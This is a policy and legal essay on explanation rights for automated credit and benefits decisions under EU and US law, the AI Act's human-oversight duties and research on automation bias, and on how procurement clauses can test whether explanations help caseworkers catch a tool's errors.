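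Under the ruling, if a controller considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides what the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion.

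This makes it harder for a company to end the discussion by calling something confidential, but the process is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to return to the court in Vienna. Few people would pursue a case over a €10 phone contract for that long, so most applicants will depend on the explanation the company chooses to give.

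Although the phone company had refused CK, the rating firm owed her an explanation because of an earlier case, *SCHUFA*, which the CJEU decided in 2023. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. A supplier that calculates scores about people can therefore owe them explanations directly. If a bank instead licenses a model and runs it on its own applicants, the bank will normally owe the explanation.

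### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR's explanation duty applies only when a decision is solely automated, which leaves out many of the systems that buyers want humans to oversee. Adding a token human reviewer does not avoid the duty, because the draft guidance that Selbst and Powles cite requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But if a loan officer weighs the model's output and decides for herself, the applicant may have no right under Article 15 to learn the model's logic.

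Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap by giving people a right to an explanation from a deployer that bases a decision about them on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk, as do those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right applies from August 2026.

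The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The supplier can't provide all of this. When a bank uses the system to assess loan applicants, the supplier may know that its model rated an applicant as high-risk, but only the bank knows whether the loan officer studied the applicant's file or simply approved the rating.

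The right has three exceptions. It does not cover AI systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. EU or national law can restrict it. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes priority for solely automated decisions.

Consumer loans are also covered by a 2023 EU directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. It lets a borrower ask for a clear explanation whenever the lender's assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of her data, even if the assessment is not fully automated. She can also ask for a person to review the decision.

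### Specific reasons in American credit law

For about fifty years, American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles a refused applicant to "specific reasons". The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Selbst and Barocas describe three purposes of these notices: to tell people that a lender has decided against them, to teach them how to get a different result, and to discourage discrimination.

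Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards. The regulation includes a sample form with 24 options, such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Official commentary on the regulation says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

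Choosing those reasons can be difficult even for a simple model. Selbst and Barocas discuss a hypothetical scoring system that adds up points for eight factors. If an applicant falls one point short, an improvement in any factor could have changed the result, so all eight are in a sense principal reasons, and the lender has to choose among them. With a complex model, the choice may also depend on the explanation method, or even on which run of that method the lender uses.

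The duty may still have had a useful effect on the models. Selbst and Barocas observe that credit models tend to rely on factors obviously connected to repayment, such as past payment history, and think this is probably because lenders must explain refusals. A rule about notices can therefore lead lenders to choose models that are easier to understand, even if few applicants learn much from the notices.

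The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. Under *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a lender that used complex algorithms could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own methods, according to a briefing on JD Supra. In a second circular (2023), the CFPB told lenders using AI not to rely on the sample form's reasons if these did not accurately reflect why they had refused someone.

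The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed the agency's official interpretation but left the Act and the regulation in place. A lender that uses AI to refuse credit still has to state specific and accurate reasons, though it has less guidance on how the agency would judge them.

The agency has since changed Regulation B. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, which took effect on 21 July 2026. None concerns the reasons for a refusal, but one limits how an applicant can use them. According to the NCLC, a consumer law centre, under the new rule the Act does not cover disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group. Suppose an applicant learns that time at her address counted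 against her, and can show that this factor disproportionately excludes members of her ethnic group. Her notice is as informative as before, but the regulation no longer supports a disparate-impact claim.

### One loan under three sets of rules

Suppose a nurse applies for a €12,000 loan. The bank's model, licensed from a supplier, estimates a 14% chance that she will not repay, which is above the bank's limit of 10%. The model's inputs were her take-home pay of €2,400 a month, her loan repayments of €700 a month, her 11 months in her current job and her record of no missed payments.

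Two of these facts are misleading. She has already paid off a car loan that accounts for €300 of the monthly repayments, but her credit report still lists it. She has worked at the same hospital for nine years, but the record lists it as a new job because the hospital changed owners 11 months ago.

Under American law, the bank could draw its principal reasons from the sample form:

> We have refused your application. The principal reasons are excessive obligations in relation to income and length of employment.

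Under the GDPR, if the system made the decision by itself and the nurse asked for her data and an explanation, the bank might write:

> Our system decided your application automatically. It used your income (€2,400 a month), loan repayments (€700 a month), time in your job (11 months) and payment record (no missed payments) to estimate your risk of not repaying. Your repayments and short time in the job raised the estimate above our limit. With your other details unchanged, we would have approved the loan if your repayments had been €450 or less, or if you had been in your job for two years.

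If a loan officer had made the decision with the model's help, an explanation that met Article 86 might say:

> An AI system rated your application as high-risk. A loan officer considered this rating and your application, and refused the loan. The main elements of the decision were your loan repayments, which take up 29% of your income, and your 11 months in your current job.

The GDPR text would help the nurse most with the car loan. She knows that she repays €400 a month, so she can see that the bank's figure is wrong and that the correct one would have qualified her. The Article 86 text could also help her spot the error, but she would first have to work out what 29% of her income is. "Excessive obligations" gives her no figure to check. American law partly makes up for this by letting her see her credit report and dispute mistakes in it, though this takes an extra step.

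All three texts mention the time in her job, so she could tell the bank about the change of owner. She could not learn from any of them whether time in a job predicts repayment for people whose employer has changed hands. If the employee who handles her complaint only confirms that the record shows 11 months, she has exercised her right to contest the decision, but no one has considered whether the rule made sense. Selbst and Barocas describe this gap, and a fuller account of the calculation would not close it.

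The texts would be much less useful to a bank employee trying to notice the model's errors. The €700 figure matches the credit report, so an employee who compared the two would conclude that the model was right. To find the mistake, she would have to check the figure against another source, such as the nurse's bank statements. The nurse can spot the mistake immediately because she knows what she owes.

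These explanations, like those that buyers can request under the EU model clauses, come too late for the employee. If 60 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants asks for an explanation, the bank can correct at most six of the errors this way. Even six complaints may be valuable, because several about the same hospital could reveal a fault that affects everyone who works there. But the bank has to look for such patterns itself, and none of the three texts provides for that.

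These duties also barely cover wrongly approved loans. An applicant who gets her loan has no refusal to contest, even if the model overlooked a debt she can't afford to repay. An employee overseeing the model would need to catch such errors too.

### Why the bank turns to its supplier

The bank owes the nurse an explanation even if another company built the model. To write the explanation the GDPR requires, the bank needs to know which inputs the model used and be able to rerun her application with lower repayments or a longer time in the job. If she asks six months later, the bank also needs access to the version of the model used to refuse her, because an explanation based on a newer version would not describe the principles "actually applied". The bank can't do any of this if the supplier provides only a score.

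The bank also can't promise the supplier complete secrecy. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it may have to give the protected information to a data protection authority or court, which would then decide how much of it the nurse should receive. A contract that forbids the bank to do so would put it in conflict with the law.

These are good reasons for a bank to demand explanations, but they encourage it to ask for whatever will satisfy the applicant's legal rights. In the United States, that could be a tool that gives up to four reasons for each refusal. Once the bank has paid for the tool, it can show loan officers the same reasons at little extra cost and describe this as support for human oversight. In the nurse's case, the officer would read "excessive obligations in relation to income", check the credit report and find the car loan still listed.

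## What must a human overseer be able to understand?

A loan officer who sees "excessive obligations in relation to income" on her screen is reading a reason meant for the applicant. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for people like her, who have to catch a high-risk system's mistakes. The supplier must make the system understandable, and the bank must choose competent staff. But the three main articles do not expressly require anyone to show that the officer notices when the system is wrong.

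### What Articles 13, 14 and 26 require

The Act places the design duties on the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. This is often the supplier. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online text, requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The system must also come with instructions that state its purpose, the accuracy it reached in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions also cover how well it performs for particular groups.

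Such instructions could have helped the nurse whose hospital changed owners. If the supplier knew that a takeover makes long-serving employees look like new ones, and that this makes the model less accurate, it should have told the bank.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables them to:

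- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- correctly interpret its output
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

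The deployer's main duty under *Article 26* (European Commission online text) is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer remains free to organise its own resources, and the article sets no minimum time per case.

A bank could therefore do much of what these articles require and still miss the nurse's problem. Suppose the supplier lists the weakness on page 40 of the instructions, the bank runs a training course, and the screen has an override button. The officer has six minutes for the file, sees that the nurse has been in the job for 11 months, and confirms the refusal.

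### When the duties start

The EU postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets the new dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also lists.

| High-risk system | When Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or deciding who qualifies for benefits | 2 December 2027 |
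| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only once their design changes significantly |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same |

According to the regulation's preamble, the exemption for older systems lets a supplier that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline keep selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design doesn't change. A private bank could buy such a system in 2029 and get none of these protections from the Act. A benefits office might have to wait until August 2030. Until the Act's requirements apply, both would depend on their contracts for these protections.

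One duty to train staff already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. Under the new text, they only have to take measures to support its development and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

### How much understanding is enough?

Article 14 says overseers should "properly understand" the system's relevant limitations, "as appropriate and proportionate". This could mean that the officer has read a list of weaknesses, or that she can recognise one in a file. Only the ability to recognise a weakness would have helped the nurse. The wording is flexible because someone monitoring a power station needs different knowledge from someone reviewing loans, but it gives a buyer no threshold to enforce.

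The Act also doesn't settle whether the officer must receive an explanation of each output. One could argue that she must, because she can hardly interpret a bare score correctly without knowing what produced it. *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's preamble, gives this some support by saying that deployers should be able to understand how the system works.

The wording of Articles 13 and 14 better fits a narrower reading, in which an overseer must understand what an output means but not why the system produced it, though a court could still decide otherwise. Article 13 requires information about the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. "Interpret" can also mean understanding what a result means without knowing the reasons for it. An officer who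 knows that a score of 14% means about 14 in 100 similar applicants fail to repay has interpreted it correctly, even if she doesn't know why this applicant received it.

The largest gap is the lack of proof that oversight works. The provider has to assess its system before selling it, when it may not know who will oversee it or how many files they will have to clear. For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment itself. According to the Omnibus, only biometric systems on that list currently involve an outside assessment body. The deployer knows its staff and their workload, but Article 26 requires it to assign competent, well-supported overseers, not to measure how many errors they catch.

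*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that an overseer has an override button, but testing whether she presses it at the right time requires cases where the right decision is already known.

### What standards and regulators add

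Technical standards may answer some of these questions, and waiting for them was one reason for the delay. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity (Data Protection Report, 2026), which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Suppliers will probably pay more attention to the standard than to the phrase "properly understand".

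In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisor issued interim advice on human oversight that referred to a single draft standard on logging, transparency and oversight (AESIA, 2025). Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which DIN, the German standards body, opened to public comment until 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

The draft's table of contents, published by DIN, has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so a testing requirement would go further, but its value would depend on who takes the test. A supplier could test a few of its own employees in a quiet room, which would reveal little about a loan officer at the end of a long day. Other clauses cover overload, reaction times and support for interpreting outputs.

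The European Commission must also issue guidelines on applying these articles. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 deal with the preliminary question of which systems count as high-risk. According to Arthur Cox, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of that category under the draft, so a bank can't avoid the oversight duties by adding one.

The most concrete official advice comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests tracking the error detection rate and how often operators override the system. It also recommends limiting operators' workload, periodically testing them without the system's help, and inserting anomalies to see whether they respond. When the system changes, the institution should reconsider its oversight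 arrangements, because operators' earlier training may no longer apply.

The checklist is less demanding about explanations. It suggests plain-language summaries of the system's logic "or the reasoning for each decision under review", so a general account could be enough. It also recommends showing confidence scores. Experiments on error detection cast doubt on whether summaries or scores would make operators more critical, but an institution that followed the rest of the checklist could find out. The EDPS offers the checklist to EU institutions for self-assessment and says it is not a formal compliance tool.

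### When a score becomes the decision

Which law applies can also depend on whether the overseer contributes anything to the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the agency had calculated OQ's credit score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

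The CJEU rejected this argument and treated the score itself as the decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The German court had reported that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The CJEU held that such scoring is prohibited in principle unless one of the GDPR's exceptions applies.

The CJEU's reasoning was partly practical, because if only the bank's final step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank would not know enough to do so. The ruling prevents two companies from dividing a decision between them so that neither has to explain it to the applicant. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that data protection law can therefore apply to the score provider even when automation is only one part of the process. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case.

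SCHUFA involved a score from another company, so it does not directly cover a bank that runs its own model and has an officer who nearly always agrees with it. But adding a token reviewer does not exempt a decision from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and the judgment is another reason to look at what the officer does in practice, not only whether the procedure includes her.

A high agreement rate alone can't prove that an officer's review is a formality. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. One officer overrides it 50 times and catches 40 of its 50 errors. Another overrides it in 50 cases chosen at random and catches two or three. Both agree with the model 95% of the time, so a court that considered only the agreement rate could not tell them apart, even though the first officer catches 80% of the errors and the second about 5%.

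A bank that wanted to look less automated might set a quota for overrides. Officers would then overturn correct outputs to meet it, which would make decisions worse without making the review more meaningful. A bank might also prefer not to measure oversight, because a low error detection rate could help an applicant argue that nobody really reviewed her case.

### Ben Green's case against relying on overseers

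These problems are part of a broader objection to human oversight as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that are solely automated, some emphasise that officials can override the algorithm, and others call for oversight to be "meaningful", for example through training or explanations. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people overseeing algorithms, which the evidence suggests they do badly.

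An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does very little. Officials who can override an algorithm often accept its wrong advice and overrule its good advice. In experiments by Green and Yiling Chen on predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants, participants could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. Green also did not find good evidence that explanations solve the problem, and much of the later research described above supports this conclusion.

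Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. If critics say that a benefits tool makes too many mistakes, the agency can reply that a caseworker checks every result. Once the tool is in use, the agency and its supplier can blame the caseworker for any mistakes the caseworker misses. Green calls this a loophole that lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

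His alternative reverses the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. If a trial found that caseworkers caught 15 of 100 errors, the agency could still argue for the tool, but not on the grounds that caseworkers would catch its errors.

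The AI Act's defenders can fairly reply that it doesn't treat overseers as a complete solution. High-risk systems must also meet requirements on accuracy, data and risk management, and Article 14 describes oversight as particularly relevant to risks that remain despite these requirements. The EDPS similarly warns that oversight is no "silver bullet" and that a system needing frequent intervention to work properly should not go into use. However, this doesn't show that overseers are effective as one safeguard among several.

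Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes overseeing AI on principles similar to those democracies use to check officials. Democracies expect officials to make mistakes or abuse their power, so they rely on limited mandates, collective decisions and review by others. Laux's approach would keep the overseers but make someone else responsible for checking them, and it is compatible with much of Green's proposal.

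A further, practical objection is that paper-based offices make mistakes too, and Green's process would delay a tool that might reduce them. American states with high SNAP error rates, for example, face financial penalties while they wait. A small town may lack the staff to run a trial, and few residents may attend a hearing about it. These problems are a reason to require less evidence when the stakes are lower, so that a tool for sorting mail needs less than one that can end a family's benefits.

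Green's general claim about people's ability to oversee systems is probably too strong. People caught wrong routes through mazes when the error was obvious, and experienced quiz teams rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. That ability seems to depend heavily on the task and the time available. This makes Green's demand for evidence more persuasive, because an agency can't assume that results from one task will hold for another.

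### Does telling overseers about automation bias reduce it?

Article 14 calls for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies from 2015 to 2025, gives little reason to rely on awareness alone. The review found that the bias depends on several factors, including expertise, knowledge of AI and the effort needed to verify an answer. Explanations could make a system more acceptable to people but often failed to improve their accuracy, and those that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust. The most promising approach was to get people to check the AI's answers themselves.

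The studies covered different tasks and forms of automation, so the review doesn't show how much a warning would change an officer's error detection rate. *Automation bias and errors* (2000) reports an older but more direct test, in which Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants in a simulated flight task about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the system, but not errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't point it out.

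This is some evidence in favour of Article 14, since the training helped with one kind of mistake. But telling people that an AI can make mistakes may be less effective than training them, as the medical students who read this about ChatGPT used its advice as before. In the experiment, pairs were also no better than individuals at avoiding either kind of error. That is a reason for caution about the Act's two-person rule for biometric matches, although the Act requires separate checks and the pairs in the experiment worked together.

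Letting people experience a failure may work better than describing one to them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people operate a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later recommendations more thoroughly. The experiment was small, but its result fits the EDPS's advice to train staff on known failures and to insert anomalies into their work.

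A bank could apply this by including some wrong refusals in the officer's training, such as one for an applicant whose employer had changed owners. The training would also need wrong approvals, such as one for an applicant with a large debt that the model did not account for. The system raises no alarm in such a case, and training on automation bias did not reduce this kind of error in the flight experiment.

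## How can an explainability clause be written and tested?

The AI Act does not expressly require proof that oversight is effective, but a buyer can ask for it in the contract. A delivery clause obliges the supplier to provide an explanation, while a result clause obliges it to show that the explanation changes what operators do, for example by raising their error detection rate. The explanation duties in the GSA clause and the EU model clauses are mostly delivery duties.

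### Two clauses for one system

Suppose a benefits office is buying a tool that reads applications and payslips and recommends granting or refusing food assistance. A delivery clause might read:

> With each recommendation, the Supplier shall give the caseworker a clear and meaningful explanation of the main factors behind it.

The supplier could comply by showing one line on the screen: "Refuse. Monthly income of $2,900 exceeds the limit of $2,000." Suppose the tool misread a payslip and the household actually earns $1,900. The line is still clear, accurately describes what the tool did, and looks the same as the line for a correct refusal. The supplier has met its obligation even if the caseworker then refuses a family that qualifies.

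A result clause for the same tool might read:

> In the test described in Annex 1, caseworkers who see the System's explanations shall reject a larger share of its wrong recommendations than caseworkers who see the recommendations alone. The difference shall be statistically significant at the 5% level. The share of correct recommendations accepted by caseworkers who see the explanations shall be no more than three percentage points lower than the share accepted by the other group. If the System fails the test, the Supplier shall revise the explanations and pay for one repeat test. If it fails again, the Office may switch the explanations off and reduce the price as set out in Annex 2.

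Without the condition on right recommendations, a supplier could pass the test by putting a red warning on every file, since staff would then reject more recommendations, both right and wrong. Explanations that fail the test still take time to read, so the office may want to switch them off.

The office could instead set a fixed target, such as catching 65% of errors. That is simpler, but it mostly measures the staff's own ability. If caseworkers already catch 70%, a useless explanation would pass, while a good one that raised the rate from 20% to 45% would fail. A comparison is fairer to the supplier, but a rise from 10% to 25% could pass even though staff would still miss three quarters of the errors. It probably makes sense for the office to hold the supplier to the comparison and set itself a minimum rate to meet before it puts the tool into use.

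European public buyers can add such a term to an existing template. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require testing before delivery against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the parties have fixed beforehand. The buyer can also require the supplier to test the system in the buyer's own environment. The wording does not limit the metrics to the model's accuracy, so an office could add the error detection rate. The office would have to write that text itself, and even the provision that refers to the annex on oversight measures is optional.

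*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which explanations improved error detection, which is a counterexample if a supplier objects that they do so too rarely for anyone to pass. Eighty people each answered ten logic questions from the Law School Admission Test with help from ChatGPT-5, which was wrong on four of them. When it was wrong, people who saw only its answer rejected that answer and found the right one 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for those who also saw its written explanation. Those who saw the explanation also agreed with more of its right answers (89.2%, compared with 62.5%). The 20-point gap in recovery from wrong answers is large, although the paper gives the same test statistic for it as for overall accuracy, which may be a copying error.

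The same researchers also tested visual puzzles with a different model. People who saw written explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of the four kinds of support, although the differences could be due to chance. The office therefore needs results for its own task.

### Running an acceptance test

The test compares two groups of caseworkers who get the same recommendations, with and without explanations.

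1. The office collects closed cases. Two experienced caseworkers decide each one again without the tool, and the office keeps the cases on which they agree.
2. The supplier runs the tool on these cases, configured exactly as staff will use it, and the office sorts the recommendations into right and wrong.
3. If there are too few wrong ones, the office seeds errors. It might attach a payslip from someone with the same name, then let the tool produce its own recommendation and explanation.
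4. The office assigns caseworkers at random to see the explanations or not. Both groups have the same source documents, the same training and the same time per file.
5. Both groups work through the same mixture of files at their normal pace.
6. The software records whether each caseworker accepted the recommendation, what she decided instead and how long she took.
7. The office compares the groups on wrong recommendations, then separately on right ones, using a method it fixed before seeing any results.

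Keeping only the cases on which two people agree makes the answers more reliable, but it also removes the hardest cases. The results then apply only to oversight of fairly clear cases, and the office should not assume that staff do as well on the rest.

The choice of errors in the test matters as much as their number. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not expose the problem, or misread evidence that did. A test made up of blank fields and error messages would make both the tool and the staff look better than they are, so the office should include plausible mistakes and keep them secret from the supplier.

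Another choice is whether caseworkers should record their own decision before seeing the tool's. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step method, which shows whether a person was right before seeing the advice. But deciding first can reduce overreliance. If staff will normally see the recommendation as soon as they open a file, a two-step test would measure a more careful way of working than the office intends to use.

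Twenty of those 22 studies also relied on novices, which is a good reason to run the test with the office's own operators. A supplier may offer results from paid volunteers because volunteers are cheaper to recruit, but they don't know the benefit rules or have a queue waiting.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose caseworkers catch 50% of errors without explanations, and the office wants to be able to detect a rise to 65%. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance (its "power") of finding a real difference of the chosen size. These conventions correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of wrong-output decisions in each group:

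*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.50 and *p*₂ = 0.65, this is 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or 167. A slightly more exact version gives 170.

Only wrong outputs count towards this number, so the amount of work depends on how common they are. The last column below assumes a caseworker handles forty files a day.

| Share of files with a wrong output | Files per group | Working days for both groups together |
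|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8,500 | 425 |
| 10% | 1,700 | 85 |
| 25% | 680 | 34 |

The office also has to establish the right answer for every file, though both groups can use the same files. Because of this work, it has to seed errors if the tool is fairly accurate. But people who find a mistake in every fourth file will probably start looking for mistakes. Raising the error rate from 2% to 10% cuts the work by four fifths and keeps errors fairly uncommon, which seems a reasonable compromise.

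The figure of 170 also assumes that the decisions are independent, but decisions by the same person are correlated because a careful caseworker tends to be careful on every file. If each caseworker makes *m* wrong-output decisions, and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same person, the office must multiply the required number by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 17 decisions each and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 2.6, so each group needs 442 wrong-output decisions and therefore 26 caseworkers instead of ten.

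At ρ = 0.1, one caseworker contributes less information than ten independent decisions, however many files she reads, so each group needs at least 18 people. A smaller office could have everyone work on some files with explanations and others without, in random order. This compares each caseworker with herself, which removes differences in skill between the groups. But someone who has learned from the explanations what to check may keep checking it in files without them.

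Published experiments can be too small by this standard. Cohen and colleagues had 20 people in each group and four wrong outputs per person, which gave 80 decisions per group. Even if those decisions had been independent, a test of that size could reliably detect only a rise from 50% to about 72%. If a supplier ran a similar trial and reported "no significant loss of error detection", the result would be very weak evidence that no loss had occurred.

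### Other terms a buyer can ask for

A test of operators shows whether an explanation helps, but not why, and some buyers will not be able to run such a test. Buyers can also ask for contract terms that make errors easier to find.

**Faithfulness tests.** The contract should fix the explanation method, its settings and its baseline in advance, so that the supplier can't pick a convenient reason later. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a way to measure faithfulness for language models, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do. A benefits office could adapt this by showing some staff a set of decisions with explanations and others the decisions alone, then changing one fact in each application and asking both groups to predict the tool's new answer. The supplier would then run the altered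 applications to see which group predicted more accurately. This takes staff time and access to the model, and a contract that names one method may tie the office to it after better ones appear. A tool could also pass even if its explanations don't help staff notice that it misread a payslip.

**Links to checkable sources.** The larger experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which 308 people answered factual questions, indicates how much such links help.

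| What people saw with the AI's answer | Wrong answers they rejected |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% |
| Sources | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |

In the experiment, adding an explanation removed most of the benefit of the sources. A buyer that asks for both might do better to put the links on the main screen and the explanation behind a button. When there was no explanation, the links added about 11 seconds on right answers and 30 on wrong ones, and a real case file would take longer to check than a trivia question. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

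A contract can require raw logs alongside the model's own summaries, because a log that the software writes can expose a failed search that the summary leaves out. The European Commission's clauses require systems to record events automatically, and require the supplier to keep the logs under its control and hand them over when the contract ends. Real-time access is optional, so a buyer that wants warnings on the caseworker's screen has to select it. The logs will contain applicants' personal data, which the office has to store and protect, and someone has to build the warnings.

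A tool's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the outputs to which it assigns 80% confidence are right. The office can easily check this by running closed cases through the tool and counting how many outputs at each confidence level are right. This is worth doing because, as Gor and colleagues note, modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. However, they found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether quiz teams changed their answers, so displaying an accurate number may not change what staff do.

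The office could use the AI's confidence to decide which files need more of a caseworker's time. Cohen and colleagues tried a similar rule on their puzzle data, accepting the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart and otherwise keeping the person's. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%, but recovery from the AI's errors fell from 37.5% to 31.2% because the rule accepted the AI's confident mistakes. They devised the rule afterwards, on the same data, so it may do less well elsewhere. An office that sorts files by confidence should still have a person review a random sample of those on which the AI is confident.

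An explainability clause can require a readable model where it performs as well as an unreadable one. Asking bidders to compare the two on the office's closed cases would show whether the office has to give up any accuracy to get a calculation its staff can follow. Bidders would have to build two models, which may put some of them off.

**Retesting after model changes.** Zava advises buyers to run the new model through the same cases as the old one, and to keep control of the cases and the method of judging the answers. Buyers may have little time for this. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI planned to close its Evals testing tools on the same day. An office that had built its tests on those tools would have had to rebuild the tests while changing models.

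A full trial with caseworkers will rarely fit into the 15 days that the GSA clause suggests for a minor version. The office could check accuracy after every change and repeat the trial only when the new model makes different kinds of mistakes or presents its explanations differently. Each repeat would need some new cases, since staff remember unusual files.

### Objections to testing

Many buyers are too small to run such tests. A town with eight caseworkers can't fill two groups of 26, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that most deployers can't afford to thoroughly test agents that take many steps. Kim and Kesari analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah in *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate and only 5.3% addressed transparency. For these buyers, even a good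 delivery clause would be an improvement.

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells argues that few public buyers are able to fill in the EU clauses' blank annexes, and that these few have little need for the template. He argues that the clauses need a library of well-developed options for each annex. Such a library could include test cases as well as wording.

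Buyers can also share the work of testing. American states often use cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract that others adopt. The lead state could run the acceptance test for all of them. Kim and Kesari warn that cooperative purchasing can lock many governments into the same bad terms. The lead state's caseworkers may also be better trained or less busy than those in a small town, so a good result there might not hold elsewhere.

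The town could still run a much smaller check. If it plants 20 errors among its ordinary files and the staff catch three, their true detection rate is very unlikely to be above 38%. This result wouldn't show whether the explanations helped, but it would show that the town shouldn't count on its staff to catch the tool's mistakes. Kim and Kesari recommend matching the depth of a procurement review to the risk. By the same principle, the town would reserve full trials for decisions such as ending a family's benefits.

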